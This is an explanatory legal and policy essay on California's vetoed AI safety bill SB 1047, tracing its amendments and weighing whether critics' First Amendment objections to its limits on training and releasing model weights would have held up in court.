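# Was California's SB 1047 a restriction on speech? The dispute over training and releasing AI models

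## What would SB 1047 have required, and how does a court decide whether a law restricts speech?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on the companies that build the most expensive artificial intelligence (AI) models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, so it never took effect and no court ruled on it.

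Some opponents argued that the bill restricted speech because the code and numerical files that make up an AI model are a form of expression. In their view, a state that tells a developer when it may publish them comes into conflict with the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars government from abridging the freedom of speech. The legislators who wrote the bill described it as a law about testing, security and harm. Judging between these views requires knowing what duties the bill would have imposed, which changed a good deal over seven months, and how American courts distinguish laws about speech from other laws.

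### Training, weights and release

The AI models at issue are very large mathematical formulas with adjustable numbers called model weights. Training sets those numbers automatically. A program feeds the model examples, measures how far its output falls from the target, shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. People write the training program and choose the data, but they don't set the weights by hand. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on additional data. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defines a weight similarly, as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs.

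A developer can release a model as a service, keeping the weights on its own machines while customers send requests over the internet. It can then watch for misuse, add safeguards later or switch the service off. It can instead publish the weights, which lets anyone download, run and modify the model. The developer cannot recall an open-weight model of this kind. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on 18 June, explained that outsiders can inspect an open model but can also alter it for bad ends, while a closed model is harder to abuse but shuts out independent experts. SB 1047 applied the same release provisions to both, whenever a developer made a model "available for commercial or public, or foreseeably public, use". The final version dropped the definition of an open-source model that earlier versions had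 included.

The duties applied only to a "covered model". Until 2027 this meant, in the main case, a model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices. A fine-tuned version counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million, and the company that fine-tuned it became the responsible developer. The smallest computing cluster that the bill regulated, with a theoretical speed of 10^20 operations a second, would need about eleven and a half days at full speed to reach 10^26. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection put the most advanced existing models at roughly a tenth of the threshold, so the bill was aimed at the next generation.

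Nearly every duty in the bill depended on its definition of "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did what would be a serious crime if a person did it, along with other harms of comparable gravity. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere.

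### What a developer would have had to do

Under the final text of SB 1047, a developer would have had to protect a model before training it, using reasonable administrative, technical and physical security against theft, misuse and unsafe modification. The security had to suit the risks, including "advanced persistent threats", the industry's name for skilled and well-funded intruders. The developer would also have needed to be able to carry out a prompt "full shutdown", meaning a halt to the training run and to every copy of the model under its control. This requirement did not cover copies that other people had downloaded.

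The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol describing its precautions, how it would test whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, how those tests accounted for later modifications, and when it would shut the model down. Senior staff had to make sure that employees followed the protocol. The developer had to review it every year, publish a copy and give the state's Attorney General the full version on request. It could redact the published copy only to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information.

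Before releasing a trained model or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, the developer would also have had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. It would have had to keep records of its tests detailed enough for an outsider to repeat them. It would also have had to take reasonable care to install safeguards and to ensure that people could trace the model's actions back to the model.

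If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained after all this, the bill would have prohibited releasing the model and most internal use of it. This provision comes closest of any in the bill to limiting publication.

Other duties continued for as long as the model stayed in use. From 1 January 2026 the developer had to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the report. Its chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign an annual statement of compliance for the Attorney General, with the first due within 30 days of release. The developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft or escape of the weights, if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The developer could not stop employees from taking safety concerns to the state or punish them for doing so. The bill also required companies that rent out large computing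 clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to cut off that computing power.

The Attorney General would have enforced SB 1047 through civil suits. For a violation that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also have sought damages and an injunction, which is a court order to do or stop doing something. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have had to consider four factors, none of them decisive alone: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had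 followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

### How the duties changed

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions of SB 1047, from the introduced bill to the enrolled text of 3 September, so an objection to the April version may not apply to the final one. The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May, according to the roll calls in LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024). The Assembly passed a much-amended text on 28 August. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) gives the official count as 48 to 16, although Senator Scott Wiener's office announced 49 to 15 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. The Senate approved the amended bill the next day.

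The spring versions relied heavily on self-certification. Under the March text, summarised in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a developer had to decide before training whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability, meaning the ability to enable the catastrophes on the bill's list. The 16 April print of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) made this step optional and renamed the result a "limited duty exemption". A developer that claimed the exemption escaped most of the other duties but had to certify its reasons, while a developer that did not claim it had to certify its compliance every year. Both certifications were under penalty of perjury, so an executive who knowingly signed a false one risked prosecution. The certificates went to a new Frontier Model Division inside the state's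 Department of Technology, and developers had to implement the division's relevant safety guidance. The final text required them only to consider official guidance.

Wiener's amendments of 5 June softened the test for the exemption. Under the amended version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a developer had to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model lacked a hazardous capability, which a new definition set below full or practical certainty. The same version limited the bill to models costing over $100 million. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reported that some supporters of regulation thought this weakened the bill. The $100 million threshold remained in July, when the law firm Orrick (2024) summarised the bill.

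The exemption lasted only until the Assembly privacy committee met on 18 June. The California Chamber of Commerce had complained that a developer cannot test a model that does not yet exist, and the committee proposed to remove the exemption and make every developer of a covered model assess the risk. The hearing transcript published by CalMatters shows that Wiener accepted. The committee also strengthened the release provision. The earlier wording directed developers to "refrain" from releasing a model at unreasonable risk, and committee staff, citing Merriam-Webster's definition, worried that this might only require a developer to try. The amended wording prohibited such releases outright.

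In August the legislature amended the bill to remove the Frontier Model Division and the perjury clause, and to replace "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". Under the older standard, a developer had to give reasonable assurance that its model would not pose an unreasonable risk. Reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence law, depends on the developer's conduct rather than the outcome, and requires the precautions that a sensible developer would take. The Senate Judiciary Committee noted that California already held people responsible for injuries they caused through lack of ordinary care. The August wording brought the bill closer to this duty, which developers arguably already had.

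| | Senate texts, March–April 2024 | Assembly texts, June–July 2024 | Final text, late August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | Same, with a $10 million floor for fine-tuned models |
| Exemption by self-certification | Yes, if the developer could "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability | "Reasonable assurance" on 5 June; abolished on 20 June | None |
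| Standard for the safety protocol | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| Release at unreasonable risk | Developer must "refrain" | Prohibited from 20 June | Prohibited |
| Proof of compliance | Annual certificate under penalty of perjury | Annual certificate, under penalty of perjury in the 5 June text | Signed annual statement, no perjury clause |
| State body | Frontier Model Division, Department of Technology | Same division; under a new board in the Government Operations Agency from 20 June | No division; nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with reports going to the Attorney General |
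| Outside audits | As appropriate | Compulsory from 2028, under the 20 June amendments | Annual from 2026 |

Two other provisions cut from the bill also bear on the speech question. The March and 5 June texts barred developers from beginning training while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The final text contained no such ban, though the safety protocol still had to meet a duty of reasonable care to avoid "producing" a dangerous model. The earlier texts also let the Attorney General ask a court to order the deletion of a model and its weights, after harm or when a threat was imminent. The final list of remedies did not mention deletion, but it included injunctions and any other relief the court thought appropriate, which a judge might have read broadly enough to cover it.

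### The questions a court asks

The First Amendment applies to the states as well as the federal government. A court hearing a challenge to a law like SB 1047 would ask whether the law regulates speech or expressive conduct, and whether it does so based on its content. The answers determine the level of "scrutiny", meaning how demanding a test the law must pass.

Books, films and video games clearly count as speech. Conduct is harder to classify, since almost anything a person does can express something. In *Spence v. Washington* (1974), which concerned a student who had taped a peace symbol to an American flag, the Supreme Court considered whether he intended to convey a particular message and whether onlookers were very likely to understand it. Later decisions have relaxed the requirement of a particular message, but a great deal of conduct still falls outside the First Amendment, even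 when the people engaged in it are in the business of expression. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Court found no free speech issue when New York tried to close an adult bookshop because of prostitution on the premises, since the state was acting against the prostitution and the books were incidental. The Court added that the First Amendment does apply when the conduct is penalized for its expressive part, or when a law ostensibly about something else singles out people engaged in expression. If a law doesn't restrict speech, it needs only a rational connection to a legitimate aim, and the state nearly always wins.

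If a law regulates speech, the court asks whether it is content-based, meaning that it applies because of what someone communicates. In the leading modern case, *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), a town set different size and time limits for political signs, ideological signs and signs giving directions to events such as church services. An official had to read the sign to know which rule applied, and the Court held the code content-based. A limit on the volume of outdoor concerts, whatever the music, is content-neutral. SB 1047's thresholds counted computing operations and dollars, which have no subject matter, and this supports treating the law as content-neutral. But its definition of critical harm included damage from a model "providing precise instructions" for a cyberattack, and it excluded harm from information that was already publicly accessible. A challenger could argue that both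 clauses depend on what the model communicates.

A content-based law ordinarily faces strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, which usually means that no less restrictive measure would work. A content-neutral law that burdens speech faces intermediate scrutiny, under which the government must show that the law serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. For conduct that combines action with expression, courts use a version of this milder test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), a case about a man who burned his draft card. The government may regulate such conduct if the rule is within its constitutional power, furthers an important or substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and restricts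 expression no more than that interest requires. O'Brien lost because the government wanted the cards intact to run the draft. In *Texas v. Johnson* (1989), Gregory Lee Johnson won after burning a flag because the state's interest in the flag concerned the message he was expressing.

Courts also distinguish penalties for past expression from prior restraints, which are rules or orders that stop expression before it occurs. Classic prior restraints include a requirement to get a censor's licence before publishing and an injunction like the one the Nixon administration sought in 1971 to keep newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Courts presume that such restraints are invalid, and the government carries a heavy burden in defending one. Separate tests apply to laws that compel speech, and SB 1047's duty to publish a safety protocol and an audit report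 would have raised the question of compelled speech regardless of how a court viewed model weights.

SB 1047 had a severability clause, so if a court had struck down one provision, the rest could have stood. A judge could have asked these questions about each duty separately, and might have found that a ban on releasing weights involved speech but a rule about securing a data centre did not.

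## Who called the bill a restriction on speech, and how did its authors answer?

Few of SB 1047's opponents are on record as arguing in 2024 that the bill violated the First Amendment. They include a think-tank analyst, a technology trade group, a law professor who had been that group's lawyer, and a practising lawyer writing for a legal website. The venture capital firms, start-ups and software organisations that campaigned most visibly against it had other complaints, chiefly about liability, vague wording and the future of open-weight models.

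The complaints are easy to confuse because many of them concern the same act, posting a model's weights for anyone to download. A critic may claim that the Constitution protects that act and that a court should strike the bill down. A critic may also argue from principle or tradition that developers ought to be free to publish, without claiming a right that a judge could enforce. Or a critic may have only the practical worry that developers would stop posting weights for fear of lawsuits, and that research and competition would suffer. In their public letters, the bill's author and sponsors addressed the practical worry at length but did not address the constitutional claim.

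### The explicit First Amendment claims

Will Rinehart, a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, raised the constitutional question on 14 May, a week before the Senate vote. In *A New Proposed AI Regulation in California*, Rinehart (2024) complained that the bill's "dubious constitutionality" had received almost no discussion, and he offered two arguments. He took the first from John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, another think tank. Villasenor had written that a company that builds a large dataset without breaking copyright law or a contract has a good but untested argument that the First Amendment gives it a right to train a model on that data.

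Rinehart also argued that lower courts already treat software as speech. He called *Bernstein v. United States*, a 1990s challenge to export controls on encryption software, the benchmark, and said that the federal appeals court for the western states had recognised code as speech and struck the controls down. He didn't mention that the court later withdrew that opinion. He also cited *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. He concluded that much of SB 1047 was "probably illegal under the First Amendment anyway".

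Both cases concerned source code that a person had written, and Rinehart gave no reason why the same protection should extend to weights that a machine has computed. He also did not match his arguments to particular duties in the bill, although he had listed those duties a few paragraphs earlier. The rule against starting dangerous training runs was an obvious target for his point about training, but the final bill omitted that rule.

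Chamber of Progress, a trade group with technology companies as corporate partners, made the boldest claim. In an undated page, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, it called the bill an "unconstitutional prior restraint on the creation of speech", meaning code. It predicted that SB 1047 would soon join a growing list of California laws challenged under the First Amendment. The page quotes Rinehart's May article, so it was written after that, and it describes the self-certification test that the Assembly removed from the bill on 20 June.

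Chamber of Progress cited *Reno v. ACLU* (1997) and *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), and said that these cases established protection for electronic communications, "including programming language". In *Reno* the Supreme Court struck down limits on indecent material online, and in *Brown* it struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to children. Both are strong precedents for speech that reaches people through a computer, but the Court did not decide in either case whether the code itself is speech, which is the point the group needed. The group did not cite *Bernstein*, the case that would have helped it most, and did not say which provision was the prior restraint. The phrase "creation of speech" suggests that it meant the duties that applied before training, but courts developed the prior restraint doctrine mainly to deal with bans on publishing.

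On the same page, Chamber of Progress quoted eight outside critics of the bill. Seven complained about vagueness, liability, harm to innovation or an attack on open source. Only Rinehart questioned whether the bill was lawful.

Michel Paradis, a partner at the law firm Steptoe and a lecturer at Columbia, made a more developed argument on 26 July in Lawfare, a website on law and national security. *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) named SB 1047 as one of several American measures aimed at AI models themselves. His argument covered only large language models, which are trained on text. He argued that such a model resembles a compilation of other people's speech, and that choosing and weighting the training data is editorial work. He relied mainly on *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court had said that month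 that social media companies engage in expression when they curate users' posts.

Paradis warned lawmakers that rules on the size, development and distribution of language models should face strict scrutiny, though he did not urge anyone to defeat the bill. He accepted that government could regulate many algorithms and that existing doctrine would support laws against hazardous uses of AI. He did not build on the code cases. He thought that arguments about "code" confuse a computer's instructions with the data it works on, and that weights belong with the data.

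*Bernstein* came up again in September, while the bill was on Governor Newsom's desk. Techdirt published *SB 1047*, a long attack on the bill by Jess Miers, a visiting law professor at the University of Akron and former legal counsel at Chamber of Progress. Two of its paragraphs were about the Constitution. Unlike Chamber of Progress, Miers said which parts of the bill she meant, writing that its restrictions on developing and releasing models "could infringe on the constitutional right to code". She cited *Bernstein* for the proposition that code is a form of speech.

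Miers also argued that generative AI services, as distinct from code, should have editorial discretion under the First Amendment, as social media platforms do, because they process and produce expression. She borrowed a point from the internet-law scholar Eric Goldman, that companies grow more cautious and less open when government makes them report on themselves. This could have supported an objection to the bill's audits and published protocols, but she used it mainly to warn that developers would avoid looking for flaws. Her description of the bill was partly out of date. She wrote that developers must decide before training whether they could make a "positive safety determination", a step the legislature had removed in June.

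Rinehart (2024) returned to the subject on 9 September in *California’s SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape*, saying that the bill probably conflicted with the First Amendment and with the Stored Communications Act, a federal law that limits what providers may disclose about their customers. This time he singled out the shutdown requirement, writing that "mandating a killswitch inherently involves the First Amendment". He again pointed to Villasenor's commentary but cited no case, and he didn't explain how a duty to be able to switch off one's own computers restricts expression. At least until someone uses the switch, this duty is among the harder ones in the bill to describe as a limit on speech.

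### What Andreessen Horowitz argued

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is a venture capital firm with more than $35 billion in committed capital and investments in nearly 100 AI companies. It was one of the most vocal opponents of SB 1047 and argued that the bill was unconstitutional. Its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, made this argument in a fourteen-page letter to Wiener on 2 August.

The main constitutional argument against SB 1047 was about trade between the states, not speech. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) said that the bill "unlawfully interferes with interstate commerce". The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate this commerce, and courts read that as an implied limit, called the dormant Commerce Clause, on state laws that burden interstate trade far more than they help local people. The firm cited *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), the source of this balancing test, and *National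 Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which a majority of the justices had recently endorsed it. It called the bill's burdens tremendous and its benefits to California close to nil.

The firm also objected that the bill reached beyond California's borders. A state may ordinarily legislate only for its own territory, and Ramaswamy wrote that nothing in the text limited the duties to developers who did business in California or dealt with Californians.

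The firm's letter cites speech cases in support of its complaint that the bill was vague. The firm objected to the definition of artificial intelligence, which left "outputs" and "environments" undefined, and to the phrase "reasonable assurance", which the bill distinguished from certainty but barely explained. It argued that courts might settle the meaning over time, but that uncertainty would have a "chilling effect" until they did. A footnote there cites *Reno* and *Doe v. Harris* (2014), in which a federal appeals court kept California from enforcing a law that made registered sex offenders report their internet accounts. Ramaswamy placed "cf." before the two cases, a lawyer's signal that they support a point by analogy. Both cases involved vague laws that threatened to deter people from speaking, whereas the firm feared that the bill would deter AI development.

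Andreessen Horowitz could have made the speech argument at several other places in the letter, but it made different arguments. It brought up American export controls of the 1990s, the same body of law that Daniel Bernstein had fought, but it was referring to the controls on supercomputers. It used them to show how quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date, since an ordinary smartphone would now exceed them. It also compared the shutdown requirement to a backdoor in encryption software, because hackers could exploit either.

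The firm also objected that software developers had never before had to certify a product's dangers to the government under penalty of perjury. It argued that executives would face impossible judgments about which risks to list, and that their lawyers would tell them to list everything. It cited research on financial reporting which found that, past a certain point, more disclosure leads analysts to make worse decisions. The firm did not argue that the bill compelled speech, though requiring executives to make statements about their own products might have supported that claim.

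### Appeals to the freedom to publish

Some critics praised open publication in terms that sound like a free speech argument, but they did not invoke a constitutional right. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that American businesses had succeeded because they were "free to research, develop, innovate, and publish" with little regulation before a product reached the public. The firm's footnote cites a standard summary of product liability law, under which a company is liable for a defective product only once it sells or distributes it. The firm was describing a commercial custom, which a legislature may change.

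Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research company Answer.AI, came closest to a general defence of publishing weights. In *What policy makers need to know about AI*, Howard (2024) explained the technology to legislators and printed the first ten weights of Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, which are small decimals such as 0.0005 and -0.0016. He argued that a list of numbers does nothing by itself, and that harm becomes possible only when someone builds the numbers into a working system and uses it. On this view, the law should regulate that use and not the publication of the weights. But the list could also be used to argue the opposite, because if nobody can learn anything by reading the numbers, it is harder to say that publishing them communicates an idea.

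In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, an edited podcast interview of 19 June, Anjney Midha (2024), a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, compared AI models to databases and other tools that have given people more efficient ways "to express themselves". He called models "neutral pieces of technology" and concluded that there should be "zero liability at the model layer" and that the law should target people who misuse them. He did not mention the First Amendment. Calling a model a tool would have been a weak basis for a speech claim, because courts tend to give the tools of expression less protection than expression itself.

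Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, wrote to the legislature on 8 August with EleutherAI, a research group, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Mozilla (2024) and its co-signatories said that open models were "crucial to protecting civil and human rights". They argued that openness lets researchers, campaigners and regulators examine a model and check whether it complies with the law; they did not mean a developer's right to publish. They also praised the part of the bill that would have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers.

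### Complaints about open source and liability

The most common objection was a prediction about incentives. Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, sent a letter to Ash Kalra and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the heads of the Assembly's judiciary and privacy committees. Politico's newsletter reported the letter on 21 June 2024 in *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento*. About 140 start-ups also signed it, according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*.

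The signatories said that developers can't foresee every use of a model, and that the perjury clause could send them to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* also reported their objections that the shutdown requirement could act as a "de facto ban on open-source AI development" and that the bill's loose terms would be "fodder for judges to interpret however they like". The start-ups' objection to the shutdown requirement was about its practical effect, though a ban on publishing sounds like a First Amendment matter. They expected that a developer who had to be able to shut a model down would not dare to release copies of it.

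Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, made a similar argument about liability. Reason quoted her as saying that the bill would hold the original developer responsible when somebody else misused its technology, and that developers would naturally stop releasing open-source models. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, also in Reason, predicted that developers would become "much more hesitant to write code and collaborate". Ben Brooks, head of public policy at the AI company Stability AI, raised a similar worry on 23 August in *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* (Brooks, 2024). He wrote that a bill aimed at the largest companies might unintentionally suppress the release of open models, on which independent researchers and small businesses depend.

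These critics' argument resembles one that free speech lawyers often make, that fear of punishment silences people even when a law does not directly forbid them to speak. But the First Amendment supports that argument only if the activity people give up is protected, and these critics did not argue that it was.

Trade and policy groups also criticized the bill. The investors' association NVCA, in its *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024), objected to possible imprisonment, the "kill switch" and the size of the fines, and preferred regulating particular uses of AI to regulating the technology itself. A coalition of research and consumer groups, in the International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024), objected that the bill made developers guarantee in advance that nobody could misuse their models. The AI Alliance, an association of companies and research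 institutions that promotes open AI, complained of "undue burdens" on open-source development.

Another participant, Context Fund, published an analysis of the bill that other opponents relied on. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, a letter from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, referred readers to it for more on the ambiguity of the word "reasonable". The fear was that a developer might take precautions it sincerely thought adequate, and a jury might decide years later, after opinion had shifted, that they were not.

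Two opponents built their examples around text that a model might write, but neither made a speech argument. They asked whether the company deserved the blame, not whether the state can hold a company responsible for text at all. Dean Ball, then a fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, imagined a skilled hacker with poor English who asks a chatbot to write a professional-sounding email and uses it to steal passwords from a water treatment plant. Chamber of Progress reprinted the passage. Ball argued that the developer couldn't have known what the email was for, and that investigating it for perjury would be like prosecuting Ford because bank robbers had escaped in a Mustang. Brian Chau of the advocacy group Alliance for the Future, writing in From the New World, used the example of an innocent introductory email that someone later combines with a link to malicious software.

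The final appeal to the governor made similar arguments. On 28 August eight organisations asked Newsom to veto the bill. They included Chamber of Progress and two groups known for First Amendment advocacy, NetChoice and TechFreedom. In the excerpt publicised in Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024), the signatories called the harms theoretical and warned of compliance costs and "broad regulatory uncertainty". Near the end of the letter, reproduced in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, they complained that some duties went further than European law and that the legislature had reduced CalCompute to a feasibility study.

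### How Wiener and the sponsors answered

Wiener presented SB 1047 as a product safety law from the beginning. When he introduced it in February, his office promised "clear, predictable, common-sense safety standards" for developers of the most powerful systems, in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*.

Wiener's fullest defence came on 20 May, after several weeks of criticism on social media, in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (Wiener, 2024). He began by pointing out that the bill did not ban training or deploying any model, require a licence or permission, threaten prison for training or deploying a model, or let private citizens sue. The bill did require safety testing. If the tests showed a material risk of catastrophe, the developer had to take reasonable steps to reduce the risk, though not to eliminate it. The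 developer also had to be able to shut the model down while it remained in the developer's possession.

Wiener said he had personally rejected three tougher proposals: automatic liability for any damage, lawsuits by members of the public, and a requirement to get a state licence before releasing a model. He offered this as proof that the bill was "light touch". Leaving out the licence requirement would also have helped the state defend the bill against a charge of prior restraint, but Wiener did not draw that connection.

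Wiener, the bill's author, denied that it banned any model. But his letter also acknowledged that the Attorney General could "prevent a company from developing or releasing a model" in very limited circumstances, after proving that the company's behaviour posed an imminent threat to public safety. He called this a very high bar that would apply only in the rarest cases. The denial is consistent with this power only if "ban" means a fixed prohibition on a whole class of models. Six days before the letter, Rinehart had quoted the clauses requiring developers to hold back a model in which an unreasonable risk remained.

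One of Wiener's three principles for the bill was to "protect the freedom to innovate, including open sourcing", and he promised to preserve open sourcing in the great majority of cases. He also wrote that asking an AI how to make a bomb, which a search engine could also explain, was very different from using one to design a new biological weapon. He drew this distinction to explain that the bill addressed only dangers beyond what people could already do with existing tools. He did not consider whether a model's answer to a question might count as speech.

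In June, the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection repeated his defence that the bill created no licensing regime and did not ban models above a certain size. But they acknowledged more directly than he had that it prohibited the use of powerful models "in extreme cases", where there was an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or enormous economic damage. They also worried about who would pay for harm. The bill excluded harm from publicly accessible information, and the staff thought this was a drafting flaw that would give advanced AI some of the protection websites have under Section 230, a federal law that shields them from liability for what their users post.

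On 1 July, Wiener (2024) answered seven complaints from his two best-known opponents in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*: that developers would go to jail, that start-ups would face new liability, that companies would leave California, that the bill covered ordinary software, that its terms were vague, that its computing threshold was arbitrary, and that its testing and shutdown rules would in effect ban open-source AI. He replied to the last complaint that the shutdown requirement covered only models within the developer's control, and that recent amendments had made this "crystal clear". He also said that the large laboratories had already promised to do the safety testing the bill would require, and that existing law let anyone harmed by a model sue its developer.

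Neither letter mentions the First Amendment. This may be partly because Wiener was replying to seven complaints he had received, none of which was about free speech. Andreessen Horowitz did not raise it either when it answered him a month later. The firm disputed his reading of the shutdown clause, saying that the "in the developer's control" condition applied only to modified copies and other derivatives of a covered model. It also said that his claim to have protected open source was "just not true", because the only specific benefit it could find was a possible tax credit that would need a separate law.

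Wiener's account did not change after the veto. On 29 September he and the bill's three sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, issued a joint release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), in which none of them mentioned speech. Wiener called the veto a setback for "oversight of massive corporations" and said that voluntary promises from industry were unenforceable. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called SB 1047 an urgent and common-sense safety bill, and the other two sponsors spoke of guardrails and safeguards.

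"Conduct, not speech" is therefore a reasonable summary of Wiener's view of the bill, but he did not use the phrase in either letter or in his statement on the veto. A legislator or sponsor may have given such an answer at one of the hearings.

### The legal reply came from outside

Three law professors, Peter Salib of the University of Houston, Doni Bloomfield of Fordham and Alan Rozenshtein of the University of Minnesota, did answer the constitutional claim directly. In *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (2024), published in Lawfare on 7 June, two and a half weeks after the Senate vote, they argued that the objection was "quite weak". They were not speaking for the bill's supporters, and disagreed among themselves about whether SB 1047 was good policy, which they said should be the subject of the public debate.

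The professors divided the critics' case into two theories. The first was that weights resemble code and code is speech, so a ban on sharing weights is censorship. The professors replied that no human writes or can read the weights, and that the bill regulated them "because of what they do". The second theory was that a model's answers are protected speech, so the state may not forbid a model because of what it might tell people. The professors replied that a general-purpose model's answers are not the expression of its makers or its users. They acknowledged that some AI laws would violate the First Amendment, such as a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government.

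Wiener told open-source developers that the bill gave them a friendlier shutdown rule than the one for closed models. Salib and colleagues conceded more. They wrote that a developer who had published a model's weights probably could not meet the bill's safety requirements, so the bill did restrict some open sourcing, but only when the developer could not certify that the model was safe. The professors thought this restriction was lawful.

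In September, Rinehart complained that the bill's backers were "glossing over" its legal problems, which was a fair criticism of Wiener's letters. He also reported that he had discussed AI policy with about a dozen people campaigning for the bill, and that only one knew of the First Amendment question, from reading Rinehart's own work. But the professors' article had been public for three months by then, and Rinehart did not respond to it. Paradis had responded in July, calling the article's argument compelling before explaining why he disagreed.

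### Who cited *Bernstein*?

The table gives the main statements of 2024 in order, with the legal authority that each speaker offered.

| Speaker | Date in 2024 | Claim | Legal authority cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rinehart | 14 May | Much of the bill is "probably illegal under the First Amendment anyway" | *Bernstein*; *Junger v. Daley* |
| Wiener | 20 May | The bill "doesn't require licensing or permission to train or deploy any models" | California's existing duty of reasonable care |
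| Chamber of Progress | Undated, after 14 May | The bill is an "unconstitutional prior restraint on the creation of speech" | *Reno v. ACLU*; *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* |
| Salib and colleagues | 7 June | The bill regulates weights "because of what they do" | Supreme Court tests for expressive conduct and intermediate scrutiny |
| Midha | 19 June | Models are "neutral pieces of technology" | None |
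| Y Combinator | June | Testing and shutdown rules "could function as a de facto ban on open-source AI development" | None in the passages that Wiener quoted |
| Wiener | 1 July | Developers need no "permission or a license from the government" | Existing tort law |
| Paradis | 26 July | Laws targeting language models "should have to survive strict scrutiny" | *Moody v. NetChoice* |
| Andreessen Horowitz | 2 August | The bill "unlawfully interferes with interstate commerce" | *Pike v. Bruce Church*; *National Pork Producers*; *Reno* and *Doe v. Harris* in a footnote on chilling effects |
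| Mozilla and co-signatories | 8 August | Open models are "crucial to protecting civil and human rights" | None for this claim |
| Rinehart | 9 September | "Mandating a killswitch inherently involves the First Amendment" | None; a commentary by Villasenor |
| Miers | September | Limits on developing and releasing models could infringe "the constitutional right to code" | *Bernstein* |

Few critics are known to have cited *Bernstein*. In June, Salib and colleagues wrote that critics who compared weights to code were "often citing" the case and its successors, but they did not name any. Rinehart had cited it three weeks earlier and Miers did so three months later, both in commentary under their own names. Chamber of Progress, the trade group with the most explicit free speech claim, relied on other cases, as did Andreessen Horowitz.

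The professors may have been thinking of a different debate. Early in 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, asked the public how the federal government should treat open-weight models. The Abundance Institute, which promotes new technology, told the agency in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024) that the First Amendment limits government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models. A larger group led by Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, warned that export controls on weights might also conflict with the First Amendment, and cited the decisions that treat source code as speech.

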